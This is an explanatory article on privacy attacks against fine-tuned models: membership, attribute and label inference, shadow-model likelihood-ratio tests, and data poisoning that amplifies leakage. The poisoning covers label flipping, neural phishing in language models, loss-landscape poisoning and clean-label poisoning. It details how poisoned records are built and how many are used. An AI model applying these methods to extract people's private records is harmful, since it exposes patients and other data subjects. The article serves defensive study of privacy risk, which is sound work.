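# Data poisoning and label inference in the fine-tuning of large models: membership privacy, attribute privacy and differential privacy

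## Fine-tuning and the private facts an attacker may seek

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. An organisation starts with a base model, which somebody else has trained on large amounts of general text or images, and fine-tunes it on its own data. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it lets hospitals and banks build tools from records that they could never publish. But the finished model can reveal facts about those records to people who have only the model. Such a fact may be that a certain person's record was in the training data, or it may be something the record says.

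In data poisoning, an attacker adds or replaces training records to change what the model does or reveals. In label inference, the attacker already knows that a person is in the data and wants to learn the one field that the model is trained to predict, such as her diagnosis. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) gives both as examples of what an attacker could do in practice to a fine-tuned model. The best-known formal defence is differential privacy, which limits how much the result of training can depend on one unit of data.

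### From base model to query window

A hospital might download a language model to build a tool that reads a new patient note and suggests a diagnosis. The hospital has 20,000 patient notes, each with a diagnosis attached. Each note and its diagnosis form a record z = (x, y), where x is the text (the features) and y is the diagnosis (the label).

For each note, the model returns a probability for every possible diagnosis. Training usually measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.25 when p is 78% and about 3 when p is 5%. The training code takes a small batch of notes, works out which direction to move each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) to lower the loss, and moves them slightly that way. After many rounds, the loss on the hospital's notes has fallen, usually somewhat further than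 on similar notes that weren't used in training. Most of the attacks below rely on that gap.

The hospital can choose how much of the model to change. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. In last-layer fine-tuning, the hospital freezes everything except the final layer, which turns the model's internal description of a note into probabilities. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) lie between the two. The hospital leaves a large weight matrix as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, but its rank-8 adapters have only 65,536 to train. Even a change this small can still carry private facts. Pradhan and colleagues trained only the last layer of an image model, and a single linear layer on top of a text encoder, and could still measure the traces left by single records. Those experiments do not establish how much more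 or less LoRA leaks.

Attackers can get at this pipeline in several places, and it helps to separate the places where they write from those where they read.

| Stage | What an attacker might write | What an attacker might read |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Altered weights, before the hospital downloads them | The starting weights, if they are public |
| Private records | Notes of the attacker's own making | Nothing directly |
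| Training code | Code that hides data in the model | Updates during training |
| Released model | Nothing | Answers to queries, or the final weights |

An attacker who can only send notes to the finished model and see its answers has black-box access. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, reserve the term for an attacker who sees only the predicted label, while most of the literature also lets the attacker see the probabilities. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, as anyone does once the hospital offers the model for download. Researchers who test privacy guarantees sometimes use "white-box" for the stronger case in which the attacker sees every intermediate model during training. They call the setting "hidden-state" when the attacker sees only the final model.

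Attackers are most likely to have the weakest kind of access. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that need a single query about the target, which any attacker posing as an ordinary user could send.

### A guessing game with a list of candidates

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) makes words such as "leak" and "reveal" precise enough to test by defining a game between a challenger, who plays the hospital, and an attacker. The challenger draws a training set D from the population and one target z from a set of candidates U, trains a model on D together with z, and lets the attacker query it. The attacker knows U, the training procedure and the population, but not which candidate the challenger drew. The attacker then names one element of U and wins if it is z.

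The contents of U determine which attack the game describes. If U contains a complete record and the possibility that no record was there, {(x, y), absent}, the game is membership inference, where the attacker must decide, for example, whether a note with a particular diagnosis was in the training data. If U contains several versions of one record that differ in a single unknown field, the game is attribute inference. In the example that Tramèr and colleagues work through, the attacker knows the label and the unknown field is a feature, such as whether a person is married. The same game also works when the unknown field is the label. With U = {(x, y1), (x, y2)}, it becomes label inference, where the attacker has the text of a patient's note and must decide whether the hospital filed it under, say, depression or bipolar disorder.

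These two-element sets describe different situations, because the patient is missing from one of the two possible worlds in the membership game but present in both in the label game. An attacker who has seen her visit the clinic every week, and knows that the clinic trains on all its patients' data, learns nothing from a membership attack but may learn a great deal from a label attack.

The attacker in that game already holds the whole record, but membership itself can reveal a private fact if everyone in the dataset shares it. Knolle and colleagues point to a published model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so learning that a person is in it reveals her diagnosis, whereas membership in a general hospital population might reveal very little. The attacker also does not always need the whole record. On emergency-department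 data, Knolle and colleagues gave the attacker only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Attack success generally fell, but some patients remained easy to identify.

Data extraction is the same game with a much larger set of candidates, U. If a note contains a six-digit patient number, U holds all one million possibilities, and judging the attacker on a single guess is too strict. Tramèr and colleagues therefore let the attacker rank all the candidates and score the ranking by its exposure, log2 |U| − log2(rank of the true value). Exposure is about 20 bits if the true number is ranked first, about 10 if it is ranked thousandth, and zero if it is ranked last. In practice, an attacker may have no list of candidates. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of language models in healthcare, describes the usual method, in which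 the attacker has the model generate text and looks for passages to which it assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. Rare and unique passages are the most vulnerable, which is a concern for clinical notes.

In the second version of the game, the attacker submits a batch of records after the challenger has drawn D and z, and the challenger trains on D, z and the batch together. In the hospital's case, the attacker could be a partner clinic that pools its notes, or anyone whose text ends up in the files. The attacker contributes once, cannot watch the training, and can only query the model afterwards. The batch may be a single record or as large as D itself. Tramèr and colleagues put no limit on how strange the poisoned records may look, so their results describe the worst case, and a hospital that reads its training data might fare better. Poisoning often improved the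 attacks they tried by a factor of ten or more. This version does not cover an attacker who tampers with the base model. To cover that, the game would have to start with the attacker supplying the initial weights.

Property inference, in which the attacker wants a statistic of the whole dataset, falls outside both versions. Chase and colleagues define it as deciding whether the share of training records with some property is t0 or t1, for example 5% or 10%. In one of their commercial examples, a company releases a spam filter trained on its own email, and a competitor uses it to infer how much of the staff's correspondence is negative in tone. Similarly, a rival of the hospital might want to know what share of its patients are dependent on opioids. That share can be a damaging secret, but the secret belongs to the hospital rather than to any one patient. Removing one patient out of 20,000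 changes the share by at most 0.005 of a percentage point. Because the share hardly depends on any one patient, differential privacy does not protect it, as Chase and colleagues stress.

### A correct diagnosis for someone who was never in the data

Suppose an insurer gets hold of a note about a woman who has never been a patient at the hospital and pastes it into the tool, which correctly outputs "type 2 diabetes". Has the model leaked her diagnosis?

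By the definitions above, the model has not breached her privacy. Her record is absent from the training data, so there is no candidate for the label game to hide. The model has learned from thousands of other people which drugs and complaints go with diabetes, and has applied the pattern to her. Ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography defended this view in an open letter about the US census, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They were responding to a working paper in which researchers predicted voters' ethnicity from name and address, found the predictions as accurate with the Census Bureau's privacy protection as without it, and concluded that the protection might not work. The letter gives the example of Mr. S., a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can infer that his risk is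 raised, and scientists established the link before he was born. To call that a breach of his privacy, the specialists wrote, "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

To judge what a model reveals about a person, it is better to compare what the attacker believes after seeing the model with what the attacker could have guessed had that person's record not been used. Comparing the attacker's beliefs before and after seeing the model would count everything the attacker learns as a violation, including general medical knowledge, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains. The guess made without the record is called the imputation baseline, after the statistical practice of filling gaps in survey data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) defines it as choosing the value t of the missing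 field that has the highest probability given the known fields.

Papers differ on what "had the record not been used" means. The attacker might have no model at all, or might have a model trained on everybody except the target. In an invented example, an insurer who knows a patient's age and medication guesses her diagnosis correctly 60% of the time from published statistics. With a hospital's model, the insurer is right 75% of the time if the model was fine-tuned only on other patients' records, and 90% of the time if hers was included. The first 15 points come from the other patients' records, so the insurer would gain them even if she had refused consent. Only the second 15 are leakage about her record, because only those disappear if the hospital leaves it out.

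Many published attribute attacks turn out to reveal no more than imputation, which predicts the sensitive value without using the model. Jayaraman and Evans re-ran several black-box attacks on census and hospital data. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value worked better than any of three of these attacks. They then built a white-box attack that finds the ten neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the sensitive value. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 whose records had been used in training, about 28% of which were labeled Hispanic. With 5,000 other records from the same population to learn from, imputation was right for 62 of the 100 and the white-box attack for 64, which is no real difference. With only 50 records, imputation was right for 24 and the white-box attack for 50.

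Those 26 extra patients are a real gain over having no model. But Jayaraman and Evans attribute such gains to what the model reveals about the population. This information helps an attacker just as much against people outside the training data. The gain almost disappears when the baseline is a model trained without the target's data.

Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, argues that using a predictive model on someone to support a decision violates that person's privacy, even if nobody has stolen data or undone an anonymisation. Mühlhoff writes in *The Predictive Privacy Project* that the violation occurs when someone predicts sensitive information about a person without her knowledge and against her will. Credit scoring and insurance pricing are the standard examples. Jayaraman and Evans partly lean towards this position, citing the computer scientist Graham Cormode for the view that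 a better guess about an individual is a privacy risk whether or not she was in the data.

The smoker example understates the hospital's responsibility. Everybody knows that smoking causes cancer, but the correlations in a specialised clinic's notes may be public only through the clinic's model, in which case releasing the model makes the insurer's guess possible. So the objection has force, and a woman who is refused a policy will not care how the insurer found out. The two harms are still different, however. A patient can avoid leakage about her record by withholding it, and a training method can limit leakage by limiting each record's influence. Neither helps against a correct generalisation, short of making the model useless for diagnosis, so the remedy for that harm has to be a rule about who may run the model on whom.

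A patient may be only partly in the training data, with her old notes included and a new one left out. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records also shifts the model's predictions on her later, unseen records, even when her health has changed, so the model may be recognising the patient rather than the disease. A fair baseline for her new note is therefore a model trained without any of her notes.

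### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio test

The simplest way for an attacker to play the membership game is to ask the model about the note, compute the loss on the true diagnosis, and guess "member" if the loss is low. This method does badly because some notes are harder to predict than others. A textbook case of pneumonia has a low loss whether or not the hospital trained on it. A muddled note about a rare disease can have a higher loss even after training than the pneumonia case has without it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) observes that attacks that don't correct for difficulty are mostly good at spotting non-members.

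To correct for this, the attacker estimates what the loss on this particular note would be if the model had been trained on it and if it had not. The attacker cannot rerun the hospital's training, but can imitate it by training other models, called shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), a test that remains a standard tool.

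1. The attacker collects notes similar to the hospital's and draws many random training sets from them.
2. On each set the attacker trains two shadow models, one with the target record added and one without it.
3. The attacker asks every shadow model about the target note and writes down p, the probability it gives to the true diagnosis. Because p is squeezed between 0 and 1, the attacker converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the values fall roughly into a bell curve.
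4. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from models that had the record and another to the values from models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
5. The attacker asks the hospital's model the same question, converts the answer in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the verdict is "member".

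Two invented notes show the advantage of this method over a loss threshold. For an unusual note, the shadow models trained on it average 3 on the converted scale, those not trained on it average 0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives the true diagnosis a probability of 94%, which converts to 2.75. That value is about 43 times as likely if the note was in the training data as if it was not. For a textbook note, the two averages are 4.7 and 4.5, and the hospital's model gives 99%, or about 4.6. The ratio is almost exactly 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. A loss threshold would wrongly rank the textbook note as more likely to have been in the training data, because its loss is lower.

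The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test can beat the likelihood ratio at a given rate of false alarms, provided the ratio is computed from the true distributions. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* cautions that the test may not be optimal if the real values do not follow a normal distribution.

For label inference, the attacker instead trains one group of shadow models on (x, y1) and the other on (x, y2), and compares the difference between the loss on y1 and the loss on y2. Tramèr and colleagues infer hidden features in the same way, using the loss on each version of the record.

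The obvious objection is the amount of computation required. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their experiments. They also describe a less demanding variant, in which the attacker trains models in advance, all without the target record, and measures how unusual the observed confidence would be for a non-member. Fine-tuning helps the attacker because, if the base model is public, the attacker needs to repeat only the last and least demanding stage of training. Newer tests need even less computation. Knolle and colleagues attacked two freely available chest X-ray models using a single ready-made model as their reference, and trained nothing themselves. Given one member and one non-member, an attacker using their scores would pick the member 61% of the time for one model and 65% for the other. The non-members came from a different hospital than the members, so part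 of this success may come from telling the hospitals apart, although a real attacker would often be in the same position.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Percentages like these are hard to judge, and the most familiar one, the share of correct guesses, is the least informative. For example, two attackers might each be tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attacker A is sure that 410 people are members, is wrong about 10 of them, and tosses a coin for everyone else. Attacker B recognises 2,000 of the non-members with certainty but cannot tell the remaining 18,000 people apart, so it calls them all members.

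| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts out of 20,000 | 10,195 (51%) | 12,000 (60%) |
| Members identified if only 10 false accusations are allowed | 400 | about 12 |
| True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 4% | about 0.1% |

A can correctly identify 400 patients as members while wrongly naming only ten non-members, even though its overall accuracy is barely better than a coin flip's. B is more accurate overall but does no better than chance when limited to the same ten mistakes. The last row of the table shows this difference by giving the share of members each attacker finds when the share of non-members wrongly named is fixed, here at 10 in 10,000.

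A false-positive limit as low as 0.1% is reasonable because most people an attacker could ask about are non-members. Suppose the attacker tests all 100,000 residents of a city, of whom 1,000 are in the hospital's data. With a true-positive rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker gets 40 correct names and 99 wrong ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be 990 wrong names, and the list would be close to worthless.

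Real attacks can behave like attacker B. Carlini and colleagues tested the simple loss threshold on an image classifier and got 60% accuracy. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the method ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Of the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members, as predicted. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method identified none of the members. The likelihood-ratio attack was only slightly more accurate, at 64%, but identified 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, it identified 1.4%, against about 1% for the best earlier attacks, so the large gains on images did not carry over to text in that test.

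Even this measure averages over everyone in the dataset, so it can hide the people worst affected. For each of seven clinical datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and scored every record separately. The score is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. A score of 0.5 means no risk, and 1 means certain exposure. The unusual note from the worked example would score 0.98 and the textbook note 0.56. In every dataset, an attacker could identify some patients almost without fail. Over whole datasets, though, the attacks looked little better than guessing, and looking only at false-positive rates as low as 1 in 10,000 did not reveal the danger.

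The number of highly exposed patients grew with the size of the model. In a set of skin photographs, no patient scored 0.95 or more with a small network of about 1.5 million weights, but one in ten did with a large image model. Other researchers had first trained the large model on 14 million everyday pictures, so it counts as fine-tuned in the sense used here. It was also much better at diagnosis. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the data as a whole.

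## Poisoned records in the training data

An attacker who can add a few records to the hospital's training data can learn more about the records that other people contributed. The added records contain none of the secret information, but they make the finished model depend more heavily on the target record. The model's answers then reveal whether that record is in the training data or what it contains.

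Adding copies of the target to the training data makes its membership harder to infer. Suppose an attacker has a woman's medical note, including her diagnosis of depression, and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. With twenty extra copies in the data, the model will predict the diagnosis with high confidence whether or not her own note is there too, so the attacker learns even less from its answer than before. Tramèr and colleagues therefore try to maximise the difference between a model trained with the target and one trained without it, rather than how well the model memorises the target.

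### A tie-breaking vote

The idea is easiest to see in a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its records, finds the k records most similar to a query, and returns their most common label. If the hospital uses such a tool with k = 5, the attack designed by Tramèr and colleagues needs five poisoned records. Four are exact copies of the woman's note, two labelled depression and two labelled anxiety. The fifth is a slightly altered copy, also labelled anxiety. The attacker submits her note as a query, and the tool counts the labels of the five closest records.

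| Among the five closest records | Her note is in the data | Her note is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies labelled depression | 3 | 2 |
| Exact copies labelled anxiety | 2 | 2 |
| Altered copy labelled anxiety | 0 (it comes sixth) | 1 |
| The tool's answer | Depression | Anxiety |

Her own record now breaks the tie, so the attacker needs only one query. The attack always succeeds as long as no other patient's note is as similar to hers as the altered copy is.

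Poisoning can create a leak where none existed. Without the poisons, if her note sits in a dense group of similar notes that all say depression, removing it changes none of the tool's answers, so nobody could detect its absence from them.

### Label flipping in neural networks

A neural network does not count votes, and its training is partly random, so no single record decides an answer so cleanly. In principle the attacker could compute the poisons that best separate the two possible worlds, but that would mean optimising over whole distributions of trained models. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the rule of thumb that membership attacks work best on outliers, records that don't fit the general pattern. The attacker cannot change the target, but can add records that make it an outlier. Label flipping does this by adding r copies of the target's features x, all with the same wrong label.

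This helps because cross-entropy loss raises the correct label's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. If p is 99.9%, then 1 − p is 0.001, and training on the record hardly changes the model. If mislabelled copies have lowered p to 1%, then 1 − p is 0.99, and the effect on the score is almost a thousand times as large.

If a model fits the target and its r mislabelled copies as well as possible and ignores all other records, it minimises −ln p − r ln(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the correct label. This gives p = 1/(r + 1). With eight poisons, the correct label therefore gets a probability of 11% if the target is in the training data and zero if it is not. Real networks also generalise from other records, so the gap is less exact, but it still appears. For one photograph of a ship, Tramèr and colleagues found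 that, without poisoning, confidence in the correct label was between 99.99% and 100% in models trained on the photograph and between 99.98% and 100% in the others, too close to tell apart reliably. With 16 poisons, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% and 0% to 2.4%, so any confidence above 2.4% meant that the photograph was in the training data.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They picked 250 photographs at random as targets and trained 128 models, each on a random half of the data plus the poisons. Each model in turn was the victim, with the others as shadow models for the likelihood-ratio attack. The attacker knows the poisons, so the shadow models were trained on them too. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 7% of members without poisoning and 59% with eight poisons per target. On CIFAR-100, which has a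 hundred classes, the share rose from 22% to 69%. To find half the members of CIFAR-10, an attacker would misidentify 24% of non-members as members if the data were not poisoned, and 0.05% if they were.

Eight poisons are about 0.03% of the training set. The poisoned models' accuracy on new photographs fell from 92% to 88%, but those models were trained on poisons for all 250 targets at once, up to 4,000 in total. The poisons did not make untargeted photographs easier to attack. Repeating the experiment with only 50 targets gave similar results.

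However, the attacker has to poison the data separately for each person, so label flipping suits an attacker with a short list of names. Testing all 100,000 residents of a city would take 800,000 poisons, forty times the number of records in the hospital's whole dataset.

### Why typical records lose most

Poisoning removes the protection that patients with textbook cases otherwise have. Tramèr and colleagues took the 5% of photographs that were hardest to attack and added four poisoned records for each. The share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 0.1%, which is no better than chance, to 43%. For the 5% that were easiest to attack, the share was already 73%, and poisoning changed it little. Those photographs, such as a horse that looked like a deer, were already outliers, in some cases because the dataset itself had mislabeled them.

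So a privacy test that samples ordinary records and finds them safe is little evidence that a training set is safe when outsiders can contribute to it. Knolle and colleagues' patient-by-patient scores would also miss this danger, since they describe the existing data and not how an attacker might change them.

Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs, because the attacker can do without shadow models. Sixteen poisons push the model's confidence in all the targets down to roughly the same level, so a single threshold works for all of them. This single-threshold attack found 43% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.1% of members without poisoning.

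The attack works best when every poisoned copy has the same wrong label. In a test with four poisons, Tramèr and colleagues got the best results by choosing one wrong label at random and using it for every copy. Choosing the most plausible or the least plausible wrong label did slightly worse. At low false-positive rates, giving each copy a different wrong label did worse than not poisoning at all. Training on four contradictory labels makes the model spread its probability almost evenly over the classes. Adding one correctly labelled record barely changes that even spread, but it can change the output of a model that assigns high probability to a wrong label.

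These classifiers were small and trained from scratch in 2022, so the exact percentages do not transfer to a hospital that fine-tunes a large model, but the same mechanism also works in fine-tuning. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, fine-tuned pretrained image models using 10,000 photographs and 1,000 poisons. They attacked a whole class rather than one record, by adding other pictures of that class under wrong labels. On ResNet50, a common network, poisoning raised the attack's AUC (the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing) from 0.58 to 0.94. The share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 13%. The attacker used a simple confidence score and no shadow models.

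### When the tool shows only the diagnosis

All of these attacks use the model's probabilities. A bank that answers a loan application with yes or no reveals only the predicted label, as would a hospital tool that displays a diagnosis without a percentage. Label flipping as described so far then makes membership harder to detect. If the correct label gets 11% with the target in the data and 0% without it, the tool displays the wrong label in both cases. In *Chameleon*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) added a fixed number of poisoned records per target to an existing attack that uses only predicted labels. The share of members it found at a 1% false-positive rate fell to zero.

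They concluded that each target needs its own number of poisoned records. With the right number, models trained on the target still classify it correctly, while models trained without it do not. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker trains eight shadow models without the target and looks at their average confidence in its correct label. If the average is above 15%, the attacker adds one wrong copy, retrains, and looks again.
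2. The attacker makes slightly altered versions of the target, such as flipped or cropped images, and keeps 64 on which the shadow models behave as they do on the original.
3. After the victim has trained on the poisoned data, the attacker submits these versions and counts how many the model gets wrong. Few errors suggest that the target was in the data.

On CIFAR-10, the attack found 22.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.3% for the best earlier attack of its kind. Using the same number of poisoned records for every target found at most 8.1%. The attack needed an average of 1.4 poisoned records per target on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, where many photographs needed none. With a small network trained on shopping records, it found 45.8% of members.

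Hiding the probabilities still helps the victim. Chaudhari and colleagues note that when the attacker can see them and uses eight poisons per target, the likelihood-ratio attack finds 91.4% of CIFAR-10 members at the same false-positive rate. The attacker also needs shadow models here, because there is no other way to find the right number of poisons. With the settings that Chaudhari and colleagues used, a full attack trains up to 112 shadow models, regardless of the number of targets. Training that many is feasible when the target is a small image classifier, but would be a serious obstacle for a large language model.

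### Unknown fields in a known record

For attribute inference, Tramèr and colleagues adapted label flipping by adding mislabelled copies of every possible version of the target record. These copies raise the model's loss on every version, but the loss on the true version is lower than it would otherwise be because the training data also contains that version with its correct label.

They tested this on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people's records from the US census, with a small network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker knew a person's income class and all the other fields except gender. Half the poisoned records listed the person as female and half as male, and all had the wrong income class. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an earlier attack without poisoning correctly identified 1% of the women, while the new attack, with 16 poisoned records per person,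 identified 30%. To identify half the women, the earlier attack misclassified 39% of the men as women, and the new one misclassified 1.2%.

Poisoning explains only part of the jump from 1% to 30%, because the new attack also used shadow models and the earlier one did not. A more informative comparison is with imputation, for which Tramèr and colleagues trained a network to guess gender from the other fields, using everyone in the table except the 500 targets. Imputation beat the unpoisoned attack, in line with what Jayaraman and Evans found for other attribute attacks. The attack on the model did better than imputation only with four or more poisons. Since the imputation network was trained on nearly the whole population, the extra success most likely came from the targets' own records, which is leakage in the strict sense.

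The results for relationship status were weaker. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, poisoning raised success from 4% to 18%. At false-positive rates above 5%, however, imputation did better than every attack on the model, poisoned or not. Poisoning helped the attacker expose a few people with near certainty, but published statistics would have worked better for guessing the marital status of many people.

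### One partner with half the data

Secure multi-party computation is a set of cryptographic methods that let two hospitals train a joint model when they are not allowed to show each other their patients' notes. Each hospital learns nothing beyond the finished model. The methods do not restrict what data either hospital contributes, and neither can inspect the other's data.

Tramèr and colleagues simulated a dishonest partner who contributes half of the training data and wants to expose everybody in the other half without knowing the targets. The partner gave 12,500 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs the same randomly chosen label, which made every honest photograph from another class look like an exception. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attacker found 16% of honest members, up from 9% without poisoning. The false-positive rate needed to find half of them fell from 24% to 3%.

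The effect on each record is much smaller than in the targeted attack, but it extends to everyone's records. The attack also breaks no rule of the protocol. The cryptography still hides everything except the finished model, but the dishonest partner has made that model leak more about its training data.

### Secret numbers in text

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so a text has no separate label to flip. Tramèr and colleagues instead planted canaries, which are records inserted to measure how much a model leaks about them. Each canary was a passage of 125 tokens followed by a random six-digit number. They added the canaries to about three million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the result. The attacker knew the passage and ranked all one million numbers that could follow it.

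Ranking by the model's probability alone worked badly, because any language model assigns a higher probability to 123456 than to 418463. The true number got an exposure of only 3.1 bits, less than the information in one digit. Subtracting the average score from shadow models trained without the canary removed this bias and raised the exposure to 7.4 bits, and two shadow models worked nearly as well as a hundred.

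The attacker can then poison the text before or after the secret. In prefix poisoning, the attacker chooses the words that precede the secret, for example by designing the form in which patients enter their numbers. Exposure rose when those words were computer code or random tokens, which are hard for the model to predict. Passages in languages such as Chinese or Russian made no difference. In suffix poisoning, the attacker knows the preceding text but cannot choose it, and adds copies of it followed by a row of zeros, the closest equivalent to a wrong label. The model learns to predict zeros after that text, so the one record with a different number there stands out. With 64 such copies, exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. As with images, the poisons had to be consistent, and giving each copy a different random ending weakened the attack.

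With both methods together, exposure reached 11.4 bits. Half of the secret numbers were among the attacker's first 230 guesses, compared with the first 9,018 without poisoning. With only 100 guesses, the attacker would find 42% of the numbers instead of 10%. Each guess means trying a number somewhere else, such as on a patient portal. Before guessing, the attacker must have the model score all one million candidates, which an operator might notice.

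### Poisons that teach a model to memorise

An attacker who does not know the text around the secret can try to train the model to memorise secrets in general. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) call this neural phishing in *Teach LLMs to Phish*. The attacker adds harmless-looking sentences to the training data that end with a phrase such as "credit card number is" and some made-up digits. The model learns from these sentences to memorise the digits that follow such phrases, so it also memorises a real person's number when one appears later in the training data.

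In the standard set-up, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on emails from the energy company Enron and hid a 12-digit number among them. With 50 poisons made from random sentences, the model wrote out the whole number about 10% of the time, and when it failed, it often got the first six to nine digits right. Without poisons, it never wrote out the whole number. Here the attacker doesn't have to rank candidates, because the model produces the number itself.

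Too many identical poisons spoiled the attack, because the model then memorised the fake digits instead of the secret. Panda and colleagues fixed this by adding the word "not", so that the poisons ended with "credit card number is not". Larger models leaked more, and the attack also improved when the attacker had a rough idea of the surrounding text. When the secret followed a short biography of its owner, poisons built on a biography of the eighteenth-century statesman Alexander Hamilton raised the success rate to about 40%.

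Some of the test conditions favour the attacker. The secret number appeared twice in the training data, and a second appearance adds about 20 percentage points to the attack's success rate. The poisons had to come before the secret. The attacker could also query the model straight after it had trained on the secret, which is unlikely in practice. When Panda and colleagues continued training on clean text, the model still often produced the number after 400 steps, but never after 1,000. A hospital that trains on its 20,000 notes in batches of 16 takes 1,250 steps for one pass. If the same figures held there, secret numbers in the last third of the final pass would be at risk and those in the first fifth would be safe.

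The effect of the poisons lasted much longer than the model's memory of the secret. Panda and colleagues trained a model on 50 poisons about a third of the way through its original training, then on clean text for 10,000 steps, before showing it the secret. They still extracted the number 30% of the time. With a model that had finished its original training, the rate was close to 10%. An attacker might therefore put the poisons on a website that the makers of the base model will collect, without touching the hospital's data.

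*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that succeeds far more often but needs more poisoned records. It assumes that the attacker knows the text before the secret, such as "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number. The attacker tries to make the model assign a low probability to every other number in that position, so that only the real one remains likely. Someone who controlled the training code could make it raise the loss on a set of decoy numbers. An attacker who can only add records has to produce the same effect through ordinary training, which lowers the loss on the records it is given.

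The attacker solves this by putting a short string of tokens in front of each decoy record, using a stand-in model of the same design to search for a suitable string. The string is chosen so that when the victim's normal training procedure lowers the loss on the record with the string, it moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss on the record without it.

Al Mamun and colleagues tried this on 100 secrets at a time, with 100 poisons for each, and counted how often the model gave the real number a probability above 50%. They report a success rate of up to 86% in their introduction, but the results for single models run from 54% for the smallest to 100%. Three Llama models reached 98% to 100%, so training only low-rank adapters did not protect the secrets. Without poisoning, none of these models gave any secret even a 10% probability. Three models that answer questions about images,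 fine-tuned on data that included medical forms, reached 83% to 90%.

The number of poisons matters when judging these results. The Llama experiments used 100 poisons for each of 100 secrets, adding 10,000 records to roughly 51,000 ordinary ones. Training also made 20 passes over the data, giving the model many chances to memorise it. In a test on one secret with a small model, 50 poisons had almost no effect, and 500 or more were less effective than 100.

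They also present a way round differential privacy, which ranks candidate numbers by how sharply the loss rises around each one. The evidence for it is weak. The test involved a single small model and an attacker who could change the loss function. The true number ranked first only when the added noise was so slight that ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to get round. At ε = 10, the strictest setting, the true number scored below the average decoy.

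### Curated data and unknown targets

A hospital might argue that none of this applies to it, because its own staff wrote the notes, so outsiders can't add records to the training data, and because an attacker would first need a copy of the target's note.

The reply works well against plain label flipping. A search for duplicates takes little compute and would find eight copies of one patient's note, all with the same wrong diagnosis. The reply works less well against poisons that vary. Panda and colleagues varied the names, jobs and other details so that no two poisons were alike, and the attack still succeeded. Their poisons also read like ordinary sentences. Few organisations control every record, either. For example, a company that fine-tunes on its employees' messages or its customers' chats lets those people write training data.

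An attacker can poison image data even with correct labels. Chen and colleagues designed such a clean-label attack for the common case in which the victim freezes a pretrained network and trains only new final layers on top. To find out which airplane pictures were in the training data, the attacker takes a picture of a dog and changes each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255, so that the frozen network's internal description of it matches that of an airplane. A human checker accepts the picture because it still looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", but the final layers receive only the internal description and so are trained on what is effectively a mislabeled airplane.

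On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, the attack raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.86, close to the 0.93 achieved with openly wrong labels. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of members found rose only from 1.1% to 1.7%. On microscope images of lymph-node tissue, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.61. The attack improved the attacker's guesses on average, but it didn't enable the more serious threat of identifying many members with confidence.

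The clean-label attack also depends on the frozen network. When Chen and colleagues let training change the whole network, the attack stopped working, with an AUC of 0.59 against 0.58 without poisons, because the network learns to represent the altered dogs as dogs again. Poisons with openly wrong labels worked better than before. A hospital that fine-tunes every weight is therefore mainly exposed to mislabeled poisons, which a label check can catch, while one that trains only the last layers is exposed to both kinds. These experiments do not cover low-rank adapters.

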